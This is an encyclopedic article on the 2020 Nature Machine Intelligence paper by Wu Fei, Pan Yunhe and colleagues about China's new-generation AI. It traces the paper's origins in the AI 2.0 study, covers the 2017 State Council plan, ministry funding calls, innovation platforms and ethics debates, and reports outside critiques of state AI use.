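# "Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China": the 2020 paper by Wu Fei, Pan Yunhe and colleagues

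## From an engineering academy's study to a national AI plan, 2015–2017

The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the short article "Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China" in June 2020 as a Perspective, a format in which authors give their view of a subject and need not report new experiments. The AI news site Synced (2020) called it the first survey to cover the full scope of AI in China. Synced also noted that it looks at the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council issued in July 2017 with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. Pan Yunhe, whose work on a national AI programme goes back to 2015, was the corresponding author, according to *A Panorama of AI in China*, an alumni article from the University of Science and Technology of China.

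Pan's first degree was in architecture. He then moved to computer science and worked for years on computer-aided design and computer art. The Computer History Museum's *Yunhe Pan* lists him as a former president of Zhejiang University and a former vice president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises China's government on engineering. He also heads the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee, which advises the government on AI projects under the 2017 plan.

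Two of Pan's colleagues in Zhejiang University's computer science college also contributed to the programme. Zhuang Yueting was first author of its 2017 paper on learning from big data. Wu Fei, the paper's second author, directs the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Zhejiang University's *Prof. WU Fei* (2022) credits him with taking part in national strategic plans for AI, without specifying a post. Neither man sits on the advisory committee. Pan thanks Zhuang for conversations and Wu for data in the acknowledgements of his founding 2016 article, *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*.

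### The academy's study

Wu (2019) gives the study's chronology in a set of lecture slides, *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展* ("Interdisciplinary convergence drives AI innovation"). In July 2015 Pan discussed "AI 2.0" with two senior academy members, Xu Kuangdi and Zhou Ji. Pan used the term for a new stage of AI shaped by the internet, sensors, big data and social demand. On 21 December 2015 the academy approved a major consulting project under Pan, "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China". Of its seven parts, five each covered a research direction, one covered applications and one integrated the rest.

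| Part of the study | Leader | Leader's institution |
|---|---|---|
| Big-data intelligence | Pan Yunhe | Zhejiang University |
| Crowd intelligence | Li Wei | Beihang University |
| Cross-media intelligence | Gao Wen | Peking University |
| Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence | Zheng Nanning | Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Autonomous intelligent systems | Wu Cheng | Tsinghua University |
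| Applications | Li Bohu | China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation |
| Synthesis | Pan Yunhe | Zhejiang University |

According to Wu's slides, leaders at the study's kick-off meeting in Beijing on 22 March 2016 advised that AI research should "lay eggs along the way", meaning that it should yield usable results before it was finished. In mid-May the team sent the government a proposal that China launch a major science and technology programme on AI 2.0. On 17 July its members met in Shanghai to hear how the central leadership had responded. An expert committee was formed in September to work on the planning proposal. The finished plan went through a leading group on science and technology reform, an executive meeting of the State Council and the Politburo Standing Committee before the government published it in July 2017. The academy did not sign off the study itself until April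 2018.

This is an insider's account. Wu is Pan's colleague and co-author, and the slides date from 2019, when having originated the national plan was something to be proud of. Other documents support much of it. Pan published the five directions at the end of 2016, and all five appear, in slightly different words, among the plan's goals for 2020 in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The government kept using them. The Ministry of Science and Technology's call for project proposals, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020年度项目申报指南*, organises the national AI research programme around the same five and offers 560 million yuan for 22 research tasks.

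Wu's slide on the Shanghai meeting includes a line about AI profoundly changing human social life and changing the world, and the plan opens with nearly the same sentence. The plan's opening may have come from the leaders' response to Pan's team, but it is equally possible that Wu copied the line from the plan two years later.

Ben Murphy, who translated and annotated the advisory committee's membership list for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, names 27 members, including all six people who led parts of the study. But the science ministry announced the committee on 15 November 2017, four months after the plan came out, so the list shows whom the ministry trusted to advise on carrying out the plan but not who drafted it. The committee also does not seem to have met often as a body. Murphy found Chinese press reports of only one event after the launch that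 all its members attended.

The plan was also broader than the study. In *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2018) listed brain-like computing and quantum intelligent computing among the plan's basic theories, alongside the five directions. The academy's study probably supplied the core of the plan's research agenda. It remains unclear who wrote the rest and what the ministries added or cut.

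### Pan's case for AI 2.0

In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) counted three major setbacks in AI's 60-year history. The first was James Lighthill's 1973 report in Britain, in which he judged robot research worthless and progress in other areas disappointing. The second was Japan's fifth-generation computer project. The trade ministry began it in 1982 to build a parallel machine with 1,000 processing units that could draw inferences, listen and speak. By 1992 the project had spent $850 million without a breakthrough on the key technical problems. The third was Cyc, which began in 1984 as an attempt to write down all human common sense by hand so that a computer could reason from it. Cyc began to decline at the end of the 1990s, when search engines gave access to far more knowledge than its staff could ever enter.

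Pan then traced all three to one cause, a mismatch between AI and its "information environment", meaning the networks, devices and data through which a society produces and shares information. Pan wrote that both research and this environment, with the social goals that come with it, drive AI forward, but that the environment is always the stronger force.

The three cases only weakly support the word "always". Cyc fits well, since the web did overtake it. But Pan's own comment on the Lighthill report is that AI was still in its infancy, and the lesson he draws from the Japanese project is that software should lead and hardware should follow. Neither has much to do with the information environment.

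Pan then argued that the environment had changed in four ways. Phones, wearable devices and sensor networks had spread through cities, adding cyberspace as a third space alongside the physical and the human. Demand for AI now came from outside universities, from medicine, transport, logistics and manufacturing. The aims of AI had moved from simulating a human mind towards systems that combine machines with people, crowds or whole cities. The data had changed from symbols to large, mixed streams of text, images and sensor readings. Pan called all four external forces, although the third is a change within AI research, and the first and fourth describe much the same development.

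Pan wanted China to act for practical reasons. More than 330 Chinese cities were working on "intelligent city" projects, and sales of industrial robots had risen by 54 per cent in 2014 to 56,000. He thought a country that was industrialising, urbanising and trying to clean up its environment all at once had unusually many uses for the technology. The closing definition of AI 2.0 is loosely worded as a new generation of AI based on the new information environment and new development goals. In *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2017) wrote that the systems would be "more explainable, robust, open, and general".

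### The five directions

Big-data intelligence starts from a weakness of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. These networks perform well, but their answers are hard to explain, and they often fail on cases unlike their training data. Pan proposed turning data into knowledge first and then knowledge into behaviour. His example was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. One of its networks proposes promising moves, a second estimates the chance of winning from a position, and a search procedure uses both to explore continuations. The program improved by playing against itself, and Pan thought this converted raw game records into something like a player's intuition. AlphaGo is an odd example, because its knowledge is stored in network weights that are no easier to explain than those of other deep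 models. Pan also cited DeepMind software that adjusts 120 variables in a Google data centre, including fans and windows. He put the gain in power efficiency at 15 per cent and the savings at hundreds of billions of dollars, though the second figure is impossibly large for an electricity bill.

Crowd intelligence organises many people over the internet to solve problems that are too large for one expert and too subtle for a program. Pan borrowed a scale that divides this work into three levels of difficulty: handing out small separate tasks, linking tasks into complex workflows, and building communities that solve problems together. In EyeWire, a game from Princeton University, about 165,000 people from 145 countries coloured in the paths of nerve cells in images of the mammalian retina. Their combined tracings helped to show how the structure of the retina detects motion. Pan wanted research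 on how to keep such large crowds orderly, safe and able to learn.

Cross-media intelligence means perceiving, learning from and reasoning about text, images, sound and video together. A system that handles only one of these cannot connect the word "dog" with a picture of a dog or the sound of barking. The proposed method links the media by meaning, so that a system can use what it learns from one when working with another. Pan pointed to work by Yao and colleagues on generating written descriptions of video. Their program uses an attention mechanism to give more weight to the stretches of video that matter for each word as it produces that word.

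Human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence is based on the premise that machines will not replace people on open-ended problems. Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017) distinguished two forms in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*. One keeps a person in the loop to contribute judgement while the system is working. The other builds a model of human cognition into the learning system, with components for intuitive reasoning, cause and effect, and memory. Pan's examples, which include exoskeletons, wearable devices and surgery that a surgeon and a machine perform together, nearly all belong to the first form. An exoskeleton, for instance, adds strength to a movement its wearer has chosen. Pan used "1 + 1 > 2" as shorthand for a person and a machine doing a job better together than either could alone.

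Pan's case for autonomous intelligent systems went against the fashion for robots that copy living bodies. He wrote that robotics had pursued this for 60 years and that most of the results had failed in use. The US military had tried out a four-legged "mechanical mule" before returning to developing unmanned combat vehicles. Pan concluded that giving autonomy to vehicles, aircraft and factory equipment was cheaper and more effective than building artificial animals, and that Chinese manufacturers in particular should take note. Xue and colleagues described an example of such engineering in the 2017 special issue. They combined a car's camera images with laser range readings and map data so that the car could locate itself and detect obstacles. Their method required the three sources to agree on geometry and on the identity of objects.

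### Adding rules to data

*Challenges and opportunities* (2017), the special issue's lead survey, by Zhuang, Wu, Chen and Pan, examined big-data intelligence in more depth. It proposed three shifts: from shallow computation to deep neural reasoning, from purely data-driven models to models also constrained by structured logic rules, and from single-task systems to general AI. The second shift is the most concrete, and a paper the survey cites shows how it can work.

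Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, trained a neural network to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. Sentences with a "but" in the middle are hard for such a network, because the mood changes halfway. The researchers therefore added a rule that any reader would accept: in a sentence of the form "A but B", the whole should have the same sentiment as B. The rule does not overrule the network outright. It shifts the network's probabilities by the formula

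q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(−C × (1 − r(y)))

Here y is a label, positive or negative, and p(y) is the probability the network gives it for the whole sentence. r(y), between 0 and 1, measures how well the label satisfies the rule. In the simple version from *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification* (Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer, 2018), r(y) is the probability the network gives y when it reads clause B alone. C sets the strength of the rule, and Krishna and colleagues used 6. The sign ∝ means that one divides each result by the sum of the two, so that they add up to 1.

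The test data include the sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Suppose, using made-up probabilities, that the word "flat" causes the network to underestimate the whole sentence's chance of being positive at 0.40, although it gives clause B alone a 0.90 chance. The positive label then scores 0.40 × exp(−0.6), or about 0.220, and the negative label scores 0.60 × exp(−5.4), or about 0.003. Dividing each score by their sum gives "positive" a probability of 0.99, so the rule changes the classification from negative to positive. If the network had given clause B only a 0.55 chance, the corrected probability would have been just 0.55, because the rule makes a large correction only when the network is confident about clause B.

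Hu and colleagues then trained the network to match both the true labels and the corrected probabilities, so that it would gradually encode the rule in its weights and could apply it unaided. They reported that the full method raised accuracy from 87.2 to 89.3 per cent.

Krishna and colleagues reran the experiment with 100 different random starting points and found a smaller gain in accuracy, from 87.7 to 88.8 per cent. Nearly all of it came from applying the formula at the end. On "but" sentences alone, this final step raised accuracy from 80.3 to 89.6 per cent, while training the rule into the weights added little or nothing. They also tried a network without the rule whose word representations came from ELMo, a language model trained on a large body of text. In a comparison that used only sentence-level labels, this network got 86.5 per cent of "but" sentences right, against 83.4 per cent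 for the older network with the rule applied at the end. Adding the rule to the ELMo network brought no significant improvement, apparently because ELMo had already learned the effect of "but" from its training text.

This counts somewhat against the proposal by Zhuang and colleagues, though one rule and one small set of sentences cannot refute it. A rule helps most where the learner is weak. Whether hand-written knowledge stays useful as learners improve is a separate question, and the "but" rule is about as easy to learn from text as any knowledge could be.

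The third shift is a little at odds with Pan's own forecast. In 2016 Pan wrote that machines might surpass people in specialised fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within the next 60 years. Soon afterwards, in the first issue of the 2017 volume, a paper bearing his name made artificial general intelligence one of the directions of AI 2.0. The two are compatible if "general" means something modest, and the English abstract defines it only as the capability to learn from experience. The Chinese abstract uses the more ambitious term "strong AI" (强人工智能). Even so, a research direction doesn't imply a date, and Pan may have thought the goal worth pursuing but very far off. The forecast also supported his argument for hybrid systems, since the case for them is stronger if machines are unlikely to overtake people in general intelligence.

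### The plan's goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030

The State Council's plan begins much as Pan's article does, with 60 years of AI history and a new stage brought on by the internet, big data and sensor networks. According to the plan, China ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition, but it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading specialists. The plan sets goals in three steps, each with a minimum size for the industry in yuan.

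| Year | Main goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with the advanced world level | over 150 billion | over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | over 400 billion | over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications world-leading; China the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion | over 10 trillion |

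The targets imply that the core industry will grow by a little over 20 per cent a year throughout the decade. Related industries would grow by about 38 per cent a year up to 2025 and about 15 per cent a year after that. The goals do not define where the core ends and the related industries begin, so there is considerable room for judgement in deciding whether China has met the larger figures.

Each step also has a goal for regulation. By 2020 China was to have its first ethical norms and rules for AI in some areas, by 2025 an initial body of AI law and the ability to assess and control the security of AI systems, and by 2030 more comprehensive laws and norms.

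## What the 2020 paper says and who wrote it

*Nature Machine Intelligence* received the manuscript on 9 November 2019, accepted it on 3 May 2020 and published it online on 16 June. The paper has fifteen authors, with Wu Fei listed first and Pan Yunhe last. This account is based on published summaries and the bibliographic record, not the article's full text.

The most detailed summary is Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020). Shi's China Daily report, *First AI paper by Chinese experts published in Nature Machine Intelligence* (2020), and the alumni article from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) make the same points in nearly the same order. Both are probably based on one announcement, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

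### Authors and organiser

The AI Young Scientists Alliance, an association of academics and company founders, organised the paper. According to USTC, Zhu Mingjie and Lu Cewu founded the alliance during the 2018 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and Shanghai's Economic and Information Technology Commission directs it. Zhu runs CraiditX, which sells AI for risk management and marketing to financial institutions. Lu is a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The alliance aims partly to match academic research with what companies need, and it chose authors from both universities, including Zhejiang, Tsinghua, Nanjing and Shanghai Jiao Tong, and companies, including ByteDance, the delivery firm Meituan, the self-driving firm Momenta and CraiditX.

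Shi says the paper has 12 authors. The alumni article names Pan and Zhu, whom it calls a co-first author, and mentions 12 others. Adding Wu Fei makes 15, so Shi may have mistaken the 12 others for the whole team.

This can fairly be called a Zhejiang University paper in the sense that people from Zhejiang led it. In a 2018 review of Chinese AI research, Wu and Pan both gave the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence as their address, and several of the other authors also worked at Zhejiang. The research agenda came from Pan's AI 2.0 programme. But the university did not organise the paper, and most of the institutions behind it were elsewhere. Pan also co-chaired the alliance. Zhu told USTC that the authors were publishing on behalf of the major players in Chinese AI, and the alumni article presents the paper as a credit to Shanghai.

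### Research priorities and how the ministry funded them

Synced lists four parts: the plan for a new generation of AI; collaboration between universities, government and industry; areas of attention; and challenges and opportunities. It reports that the plan focuses on turning big data into structured knowledge and on supporting human decisions. The first is big-data intelligence as Zhuang, Wu, Chen and Pan described it in 2017, and the second is close to hybrid-augmented intelligence. None of the summaries mentions crowd intelligence.

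The summaries also differ on the paper's claim about 2030. According to Shi, the authors write that China will be the world's top AI innovation centre by then, while the alumni article's wording is "one of the world's top centers". Either way, the authors were most likely restating the plan's goal rather than making their own forecast.

The Ministry of Science and Technology funded work on the five directions through calls for proposals. Its 2020 call divides 22 tasks into basic theory (5), common key technologies (11), sensing and chips (1) and applications (5). The ministry typically funds one or two projects per task, each lasting three to five years and involving at most ten organisations. If the two best proposals score about the same but take clearly different technical approaches, the ministry can fund both, then compare their progress after a first phase and decide how to continue.

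One task in the call is automatic marking of handwritten exams and homework, which the ministry justifies by the load on China's ten million or so teachers. It draws on three of the five directions, since it uses large stores of educational data, combines text with images of handwriting and formulas, and produces a system meant to work alongside teachers. The finished system has to meet these targets on real papers from lower and upper secondary schools:

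| Function | Minimum target |
|---|---|
| Working out the layout of a complex page | 99% accuracy |
| Reading characters in Chinese and English essays | 98% accuracy |
| Reading handwritten text, drawings and formulas | 96% accuracy |
| Scoring essays and short humanities answers | 99% of the agreement between human markers |
| Scoring the steps of typical science solutions | 95% of the agreement between human markers |
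| Detecting plagiarism | 98% accuracy |
| Regular use | 10 schools |

The scoring targets compare how often the program agrees with teachers to how often teachers agree with one another. If two teachers give the same mark to 80 essays out of 100, the program must match a teacher on at least 79.2 per cent of essays. That is a sensible way to grade a task with no single right answer, though a program could meet the target by reproducing the teachers' shared prejudices. In an earlier draft, the Ministry of Science and Technology had asked for 99 per cent of a human expert's level, without saying how to measure it, and for regular use in 100 schools. The final text defines the measurement more clearly and reduces the rollout to a tenth of that size.

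The state intended others to pay for most of this. For common technologies and applications, participants had to find at least two yuan from other sources for every yuan from the central government. For chips the ratio was one to one, and basic theory had no such requirement. The ministry's 2018 call, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2018年度项目申报指南*, had offered 870 million yuan for 16 tasks and asked for only one yuan of outside money per state yuan on common technologies. The average state budget per task fell from about 54 million yuan in 2018 to about 25 million in 2020. It stayed at about that level in the next call, in which China's Ministry of Science and Technology (2021) offered 534 million yuan for 21 tasks under the same five directions.

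### Platforms and experimental zones

The summaries give two examples of collaboration. The ministry had set up 15 open innovation platforms, each led by a company and devoted to one field, and it planned about 20 experimental zones by 2023.

The ministry published the rules for the platforms on 1 August 2019, in *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work*. A leading company applies to run a platform in a particular field, and in principle each field gets one platform. The company must commit its own money, staff and infrastructure. In return for the national title, it must offer outsiders test datasets, software interfaces, model libraries and packaged algorithms, so that small firms can build products without developing the underlying technology. It may charge for some of this. The ministry can close a platform if the company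 stops doing its job or if the platform harms society.

Four of the first five platforms went to Baidu for autonomous driving, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. On 29 August, four weeks after the rules came out, ten more companies joined at a conference in Shanghai. EqualOcean's *10 Companies Join China's National Open Platform for Next Generation AI* lists all ten companies' fields, and China Daily's *Top 10 open innovation platforms for next generation AI* (2019) confirms those of Huawei, Xiaomi and JD.com.

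| Company | Field |
|---|---|
| Yitu | Visual computing |
| Megvii | Image sensing |
| Hikvision | Video sensing |
| Huawei | Basic software and hardware |
| Ping An | Inclusive finance |
| JD.com | Supply chains |
| Mininglamp | Marketing |
| Qihoo 360 | Cybersecurity |
| TAL | Education |
| Xiaomi | Smart homes |

Under the rules, the fields should be clearly distinct, but Yitu, Megvii and Hikvision all work on computer vision, and "visual computing" is hard to separate from "image sensing". The ministry seems to have sometimes defined fields to fit companies it already wanted. The rules also put the heads of existing platforms among the experts who review new applicants, so established companies can influence who joins them. Designation does not give a company a legal monopoly. Momenta, for example, competes with Baidu in self-driving, and someone from Momenta helped write the paper. The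 summaries name four companies as authors' employers, and none of them is in the table or is Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent or iFlytek.

The experimental zones were for cities and a few counties. In *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019), the ministry gave them three main kinds of work besides building infrastructure. They were to demonstrate AI in fields from farming to elderly care, and to try out policies on matters such as data access, intellectual property and security. They were also to run long-term "social experiments", recording how AI affected people's behaviour, jobs and incomes. The ministry would then offer what worked as a model to the rest of the country. It had approved 11 zones by March 2020.

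The entry conditions made that last step harder. In principle, a city needed a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan, related industries worth more than 20 billion, strong research institutes and its own AI fund. Twenty cities at that minimum would together have a core industry of 100 billion yuan, two thirds of the plan's national target for 2020. A policy that works in such cities may not work in a poorer one with no AI companies. The ministry chose the experts who assessed the cities' proposals mainly from two bodies, one of which was Pan's advisory committee. Pan, the paper's corresponding author, was therefore describing a scheme in which his own committee had a part.

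### Applications

Synced lists AI for everyday consumers, autonomous driving, medicine and conversational AI for household and other connected devices. Shi and the alumni article add finance. These areas match the authors' employers rather well, since Meituan and ByteDance serve consumers, Momenta works on driving and CraiditX works on finance. Manufacturing does not appear in any of the summaries, although Pan's 2016 article emphasized it and two of the five application tasks in the ministry's 2020 call concern factories. The paper may still discuss it, since the alumni article ends its list with "other industries".

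The 2020 call contains no task for ordinary consumer services, perhaps because companies were already investing in them. Its tasks for the other areas give some idea of what the government wanted from each.

In finance, the Ministry of Science and Technology asked for a knowledge graph, a database that stores things and the relations between them as a network. It would connect shares, futures, bonds, listed companies and people, so that a bank could trace a risk from one to another. The system had to follow chains of at least four connections through a network of 100 million points in under a second on average. At least five financial institutions had to try it.

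In the driving task, a human driver and an automated system would share control of the car. The system would estimate what the driver intends and work out who should have control in an emergency. Drivers' ratings of how predictable and satisfactory they found it had to be at least 8 out of 10. Shared control is a more modest aim than a driverless car, and closer to Pan's idea of hybrid intelligence.

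In medicine, one task was to build an assistant for doctors. It would extract causal knowledge from clinical records, treatment guidelines and medical literature, then use it to help with diagnosis, treatment and follow-up. This is a direct example of turning data into structured knowledge that supports human decisions. The knowledge's clinical coverage had to exceed 90 per cent, and inferences from it had to be more than 95 per cent accurate. The assistant was to work in at least five top-grade hospitals and ten primary-care institutions.

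For conversation, the ministry wanted a customer-service system for telephone, text and face-to-face use that responded correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The system also had to pass a version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, in at least three fields. Applicants designed this test themselves, which makes it a weak check.

### Challenges and remedies

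According to Synced, the paper begins its assessment with China's strengths, which were face, speech and visual recognition, Chinese language processing, and a huge market of about 840 million internet users. The weaknesses were a shortage of top talent, an immature AI ecosystem and unresolved ethical problems. According to the alumni article from USTC, the authors proposed training more people, setting standards for AI ethics and supporting long-term basic research.

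The call for more specialists echoed the 2017 plan. Universities already had instructions to train them and strengthen basic research under the *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. Lu Cewu, the alliance's co-founder, called talent a long-term issue and the biggest driver of the new generation of AI.

"Ecosystem" is vaguer, and none of the summaries defines it. It usually means the suppliers, software tools, shared data and standards that surround a technology. Basic research seems to be the proposed remedy for this problem, which suggests that the authors thought China depended too much on theories and tools from elsewhere. The summaries do not mention high-end chips, which the 2017 plan listed among China's weaknesses.

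*The Next Breakthroughs of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhuang, Cai and colleagues, 2020), a short article cited in the paper, with Wu Fei as last author, gives some idea of the basic research Wu, Pan and colleagues had in mind. Zhuang and colleagues wrote that existing systems do well on predefined tasks but cannot learn by themselves from experience or reason intuitively. They expected work with neuroscience, physics, mathematics, psychology and other fields to overcome these limits. Most of their examples, however, show AI helping other fields. A program called Atom2Vec, for instance, learned the basic properties of atoms from a database of known compounds, which made it possible to reconstruct the periodic table within hours. The only example that clearly supports their thesis is that specially structured optical materials might run deep-learning computations faster and with less power than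 electronics.

### What "ethics" probably covered

None of the summaries specifies which ethical problems the authors meant. The paper's references include work on bias, privacy and governance, so the authors probably discussed those, but the references don't show what they argued.

Zhuang and colleagues wrote that most industries keep their data in separate "islands", which makes it hard to train good models, but that combining the data would conflict with people's growing wish to keep it private. Their answer was federated learning, in which each organisation trains a shared model on its own data and sends out only the resulting changes to the model, not the records themselves. Two hospitals could do this with similar records on different patients, and a bank and a shop could do it with different records on the same customers. The method removes the need to pool data, but it does not determine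 whether a company should have collected the data in the first place.

Wu, Huang and Gong (2020) surveyed the wider subject in the same months, in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*. The first author is Wu Wenjun, not Wu Fei. They organised the survey around privacy, safety, transparency, accountability and fairness, and looked for techniques that could implement each principle in software.

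Fairness shows how difficult that is. Wu Wenjun and colleagues listed several definitions and noted that some are incompatible. Suppose a lender has two groups of 100 applicants, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. If the lender could predict this perfectly, it would approve only those 90 people. This satisfies equal opportunity, because everyone who would repay gets a loan, but it violates demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. If the lender instead approves 45 in each group, it has to refuse 15 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the second who will not. Better software cannot remove this conflict, so someone has to choose which definition matters more.

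Safety was no closer to a solution. An attacker can make a car's vision system miss a pedestrian by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Testing can find some of these cases but cannot try every alteration. Formal verification would prove mathematically that a network behaves correctly on all permitted inputs, but Wu Wenjun and colleagues judged that no mature method could handle modern deep-learning systems. The Ministry of Science and Technology's 2020 call nevertheless asked applicants to formally verify at least three common types of model with a million parameters or more. The draft call had placed this task under basic theory, but the final version moved it to common technologies, which required two yuan of outside funding for each yuan from the state.

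In June 2019, a governance committee set up by the ministry had already published eight principles: harmony and human-friendliness, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and "agile governance", meaning rules that adapt as the technology changes. Under these principles, developers should reduce discrimination as far as possible, let people withdraw consent to the use of their data, and avoid data and platform monopolies. The principles set no penalties of their own, but the platform rules gave them some force by requiring platform companies to comply and allowing the ministry to close a harmful platform. The goal of avoiding platform monopolies is in some tension with the policy of naming one leading company per field.

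Wu Wenjun and colleagues acknowledged gaps in China's work. Chinese companies had released fewer open-source tools for explaining AI decisions than American companies had, few Chinese AI researchers knew the main international conference on fairness, and computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and sociologists mostly worked separately. The group recommended international agreement on principles, more joint research, development tools with built-in ethical checks, a set of important test cases for experts from different fields to work on together, and ethics education for everyone involved. They said much less about the state's use of AI. Their survey mentions that attackers might fool facial recognition, one of the strengths that Synced reports from the 2020 paper. It does not discuss how the authorities running such systems might misuse them.

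## How the paper was received and used after June 2020

Chinese press coverage of the paper was largely about what kind of "first" it was. In China Daily, Shi called it the first time Chinese experts had published an AI-themed article in a top global academic journal. This is almost certainly false. In *Beijing's central role in global artificial intelligence research*, AlShebli, Cheng and colleagues (2022) sorted 2.2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2019 by the city of the last author. Beijing had produced more of them than any other city since 2002, and since 2007 its papers had also attracted the most citations in the two years after publication. Some of that work very likely appeared in leading journals. Pan had also published his founding article on AI 2.0 in English in 2016, though in *Engineering*, the Chinese Academy of Engineering's own journal, which Shi may not have counted.

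Other outlets made narrower claims. USTC described the paper as the first "panoramic" one by Chinese scientists on AI in China to appear in a top international journal. People's Daily Online made a narrower claim still, calling it the first panoramic study of China's AI industry in one of *Nature*'s sister journals. Shi may have dropped the word "panoramic" from a shared announcement.

The narrower claims depend on what counts as a panorama. *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* (Wu, Wang and Pan, 2017) had already surveyed AI engineering in China, from supercomputers and biometric systems to the views of prominent Chinese thinkers. None of the three worked on the 2020 paper. Their survey was a preprint, so it does not refute a claim about journals. The survey by Wu Wenjun and colleagues appeared in a journal a few months before the 2020 paper, but it covered only ethics and governance.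 The version of the claim in People's Daily Online is probably true, but it is a small distinction because *Nature Machine Intelligence* was then only a year and a half old.

Translation probably explains why one summary describes the 2030 goal as becoming "the top" centre and the other as becoming "one of" the top centres. The plan's Chinese phrase is 世界主要人工智能创新中心. Chinese has no articles, and 主要 can mean "main" or "major". DigiChina chose "primary", and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also has "the primary center for AI innovation". Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2024), wrote that China would be "a leading country". The plan also calls for Chinese theory, technology and applications to be world-leading by 2030, which slightly favours "main".

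### Pan's keynote in Shanghai

The paper's organisers publicised it largely themselves. On 11 July 2020 the AI Young Scientists Alliance co-hosted an online forum at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, with support from Zhu Mingjie's company, CraiditX. Lu Cewu chaired a panel on the story behind the paper. According to People's Daily Online, Zhu told the audience that writing it had been very hard, and that the authors wanted to "tell the world" what China's AI applications were really like and what the country planned next.

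Pan gave the keynote, "Challenges and Opportunities for China's New Generation of AI". He said that Chinese AI had already entered the most widely pursued fields, such as image and speech recognition, translation and autonomous systems, and should now explore "no man's land". He said researchers should pay attention to both the international frontier of the discipline and the applications the country urgently needed, then work from applications to models and from models to theory.

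The ministry's exam-marking task shows how this might work. To score each step of a pupil's science solution, researchers need a model that can read handwritten formulas and follow an argument. If the same model also works on contracts or medical notes, they may have contributed to theory by finding something general about how machines can check reasoning.

Pan's route fits the academy leaders' earlier advice to "lay eggs along the way", but it is harder to reconcile with the paper's call for long-term support of basic research, because people working on a problem that a school or factory needs solved this year seldom have time for theory. The news report gives no example of a theory reached this way. Gao Wen, who had led the cross-media part of the academy's study, told the forum that AI was good at perception but weaker at cognition, and that he expected large advances in communication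 through language.

### Citations

By June 2026 Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed 239 works that cited the paper, or about 40 a year. Scholars therefore know the paper, but the count doesn't measure how much they rely on it. Khanal and colleagues cite it in two footnotes, one supporting the statement that the central government has treated AI as a strategic priority since 2017 and the other supporting a remark about how large the central government's role has been. They take no data or argument from the paper, and their own thesis is that existing studies have neglected local governments. They cite the paper only in passing, but the other citing works may use it differently.

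### A "wish list" and what the state wanted from it

Nobody seems to have published a critique of the paper, but outside researchers have written a good deal about the 2017 plan. Their work helps show what the insiders' account includes and leaves out.

One such study, *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* by Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), came out online on 17 June, a day after the paper. Wu Fei, Pan and their co-authors cite a preprint of it. Roberts and colleagues, most of them at the Oxford Internet Institute, examined the plan's policy background, ethics and regulation. They describe the plan as a highly incentivised "wish list" rather than a central directive. The central government lists what it would like, and companies and local governments decide which items to pursue. Provincial leaders have good reason to respond to the list because they serve short terms and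 win promotion largely through economic growth. The city of Tianjin, for example, set up a $5 billion AI fund at about the time the plan came out.

The same incentives can waste money. Roberts and colleagues point out that nobody effectively reviews local spending, and that local politicians expect the central government to rescue failed projects. They cite port building on the east coast, where provinces built for prestige and ended up with too much capacity.

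This agrees with the insiders' account of universities, governments and companies working together, but it also explains what each side gains. The ministry's rules for open innovation platforms mostly set out what a company must provide. According to Roberts and colleagues, a chosen company could expect preferential treatment in bidding for contracts, easier access to finance and sometimes protection of its market share. The chosen companies still competed with each other. All of them were developing smart-city technology, which was officially Alibaba's field.

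The two accounts differ most on the state's use of AI. Roberts and colleagues discuss the authorities' use of facial recognition and phone apps to track Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They also describe court software that alerts a judge's superiors when a ruling departs from those in similar cases, although people who had used such systems found them too imprecise. They argue that China's privacy rules increasingly restrained companies but left the government free to collect data under broad exemptions for security, health and "significant public interests".

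Their medical example shows how business and government could work together against patients' interests. WeDoctor, a health company backed by Tencent, agreed with local governments to give rural people free check-ups, including blood tests and electrocardiograms. The system automatically linked the results to each person's identification number and uploaded them to WeDoctor's cloud without the patients' consent. WeDoctor then used the data, with some anonymisation, to train products such as a diagnostic assistant for village doctors. Patients in places with few doctors may well have benefited. But they had no say in how their records were used, and the local government, which might have protected them, was a partner in the scheme.

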